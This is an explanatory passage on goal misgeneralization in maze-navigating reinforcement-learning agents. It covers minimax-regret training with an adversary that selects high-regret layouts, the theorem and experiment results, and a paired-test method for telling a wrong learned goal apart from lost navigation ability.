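An obvious remedy is to add training mazes with the goal elsewhere. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. But designers may not know which regularity to break. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use a program to find high-regret layouts, which can reveal that the agent has learned the wrong goal. Many of the teachers that choose training mazes for the MiniGrid tests also favour high regret, but this study examines whether the agent learns the right goal.

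The regret of a policy π in a layout θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose the best possible return is 1 in every maze, and a corner-seeking mouse earns 1 when the cheese is in the corner and 0 otherwise. If 1% of training mazes have the cheese elsewhere, the mouse averages 0.99. Ordinary training maximises this average and may stop improving the mouse at this point, because only 0.01 is left to gain. But in that 1% of mazes the mouse's regret is 1, the highest possible.

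Minimax training uses a second program, the adversary, to look for layouts with high regret.

1. The adversary draws new mazes from the generator and estimates the policy's regret in each.
2. It stores the mazes with the highest regret and discards those the policy already handles well. Mazes with the cheese away from the corner build up in the store.
3. The policy trains on the stored mazes. If half of them have the cheese elsewhere, a corner-seeking mouse averages only 0.5, so training now strongly favours going to the cheese.
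4. As the policy improves, its regret in these mazes falls, and the adversary replaces them with others that are still difficult.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can accept a corner-seeking policy if the share of revealing layouts is no larger than the allowed shortfall in return. They also prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum comes within ε of the best possible return under any mixture of the available layouts. The second proof assumes that the adversary always finds the mixture with the highest regret, but a similar guarantee holds if the adversary comes close to doing so.

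The tests used 13-by-13 mazes in which a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese. In one task, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training kept producing mice that went to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods avoided this at 1%, and some at lower shares. In another task, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the mouse could wrongly learn to go to the dish. There, ordinary training already worked when the cheese was off the dish in about 1% of the mazes.

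The best version combined ACCEL, which edits stored mazes, with exact regret, calculated using a program that finds the shortest path. It worked well in every task when the training mazes included some that separated the two goals, even at the lowest share tested, 1 in 100,000. When the training mazes included none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

Exact regret is seldom available, so in practice it is estimated using the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a layout. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in a third task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests and only the chests earn reward. Training layouts usually had more chests than keys, so a mouse could learn to collect every key it saw. If a mouse has never opened more than one of three chests in a maze and still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although it could do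 much better.

The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual layouts. Its guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see the whole maze, because even the best policy then takes wrong turns. The adversary may concentrate on layouts where some regret is unavoidable, in which case training does less to correct a wrong goal in other layouts. The agents in all three tasks received a complete map, so the results do not show how well the method would work for a robot with only local sensors.

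### Recording where the agent went

The usual success, collision and timeout rates don't show whether an agent pursued the wrong goal. A mouse that walks straight to the corner and waits there counts as a timeout, just like one stuck in a dead end. The test must therefore record which place or object the agent reached first, and where it ended up if it reached neither. Brown and Young did this by counting three outcomes for each pair of objects: the first, the second, or neither within 200 steps.

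An agent can reach one place by accident while heading for another. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, an agent on its way to a yellow line crossed an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference. Experimenters should also leave out mazes where the routes to the two places never separate, as Mini and colleagues did.

A paired test can distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that has lost the ability to navigate. The experimenter keeps the walls and starting position the same, and runs the agent once with the goal in its usual corner and once with the goal elsewhere. The experimenter also uses a reference planner to confirm that the agent can reach both goal positions.

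| Goal in the usual corner | Goal elsewhere | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | No sign of a wrong goal |
| Reaches the goal | Goes to the corner | Wrong goal |
| Reaches the goal | Gets stuck on the way | Harder route, or conflict between the two targets |
| Gets stuck | Gets stuck | Lost ability or perception fault |

If the agent gets stuck only when the goal is moved from its usual place, a second agent trained with the goal at random positions can serve as a control. If the second agent reaches the moved goal in the same mazes, the first agent's training is the more likely cause of its failure.
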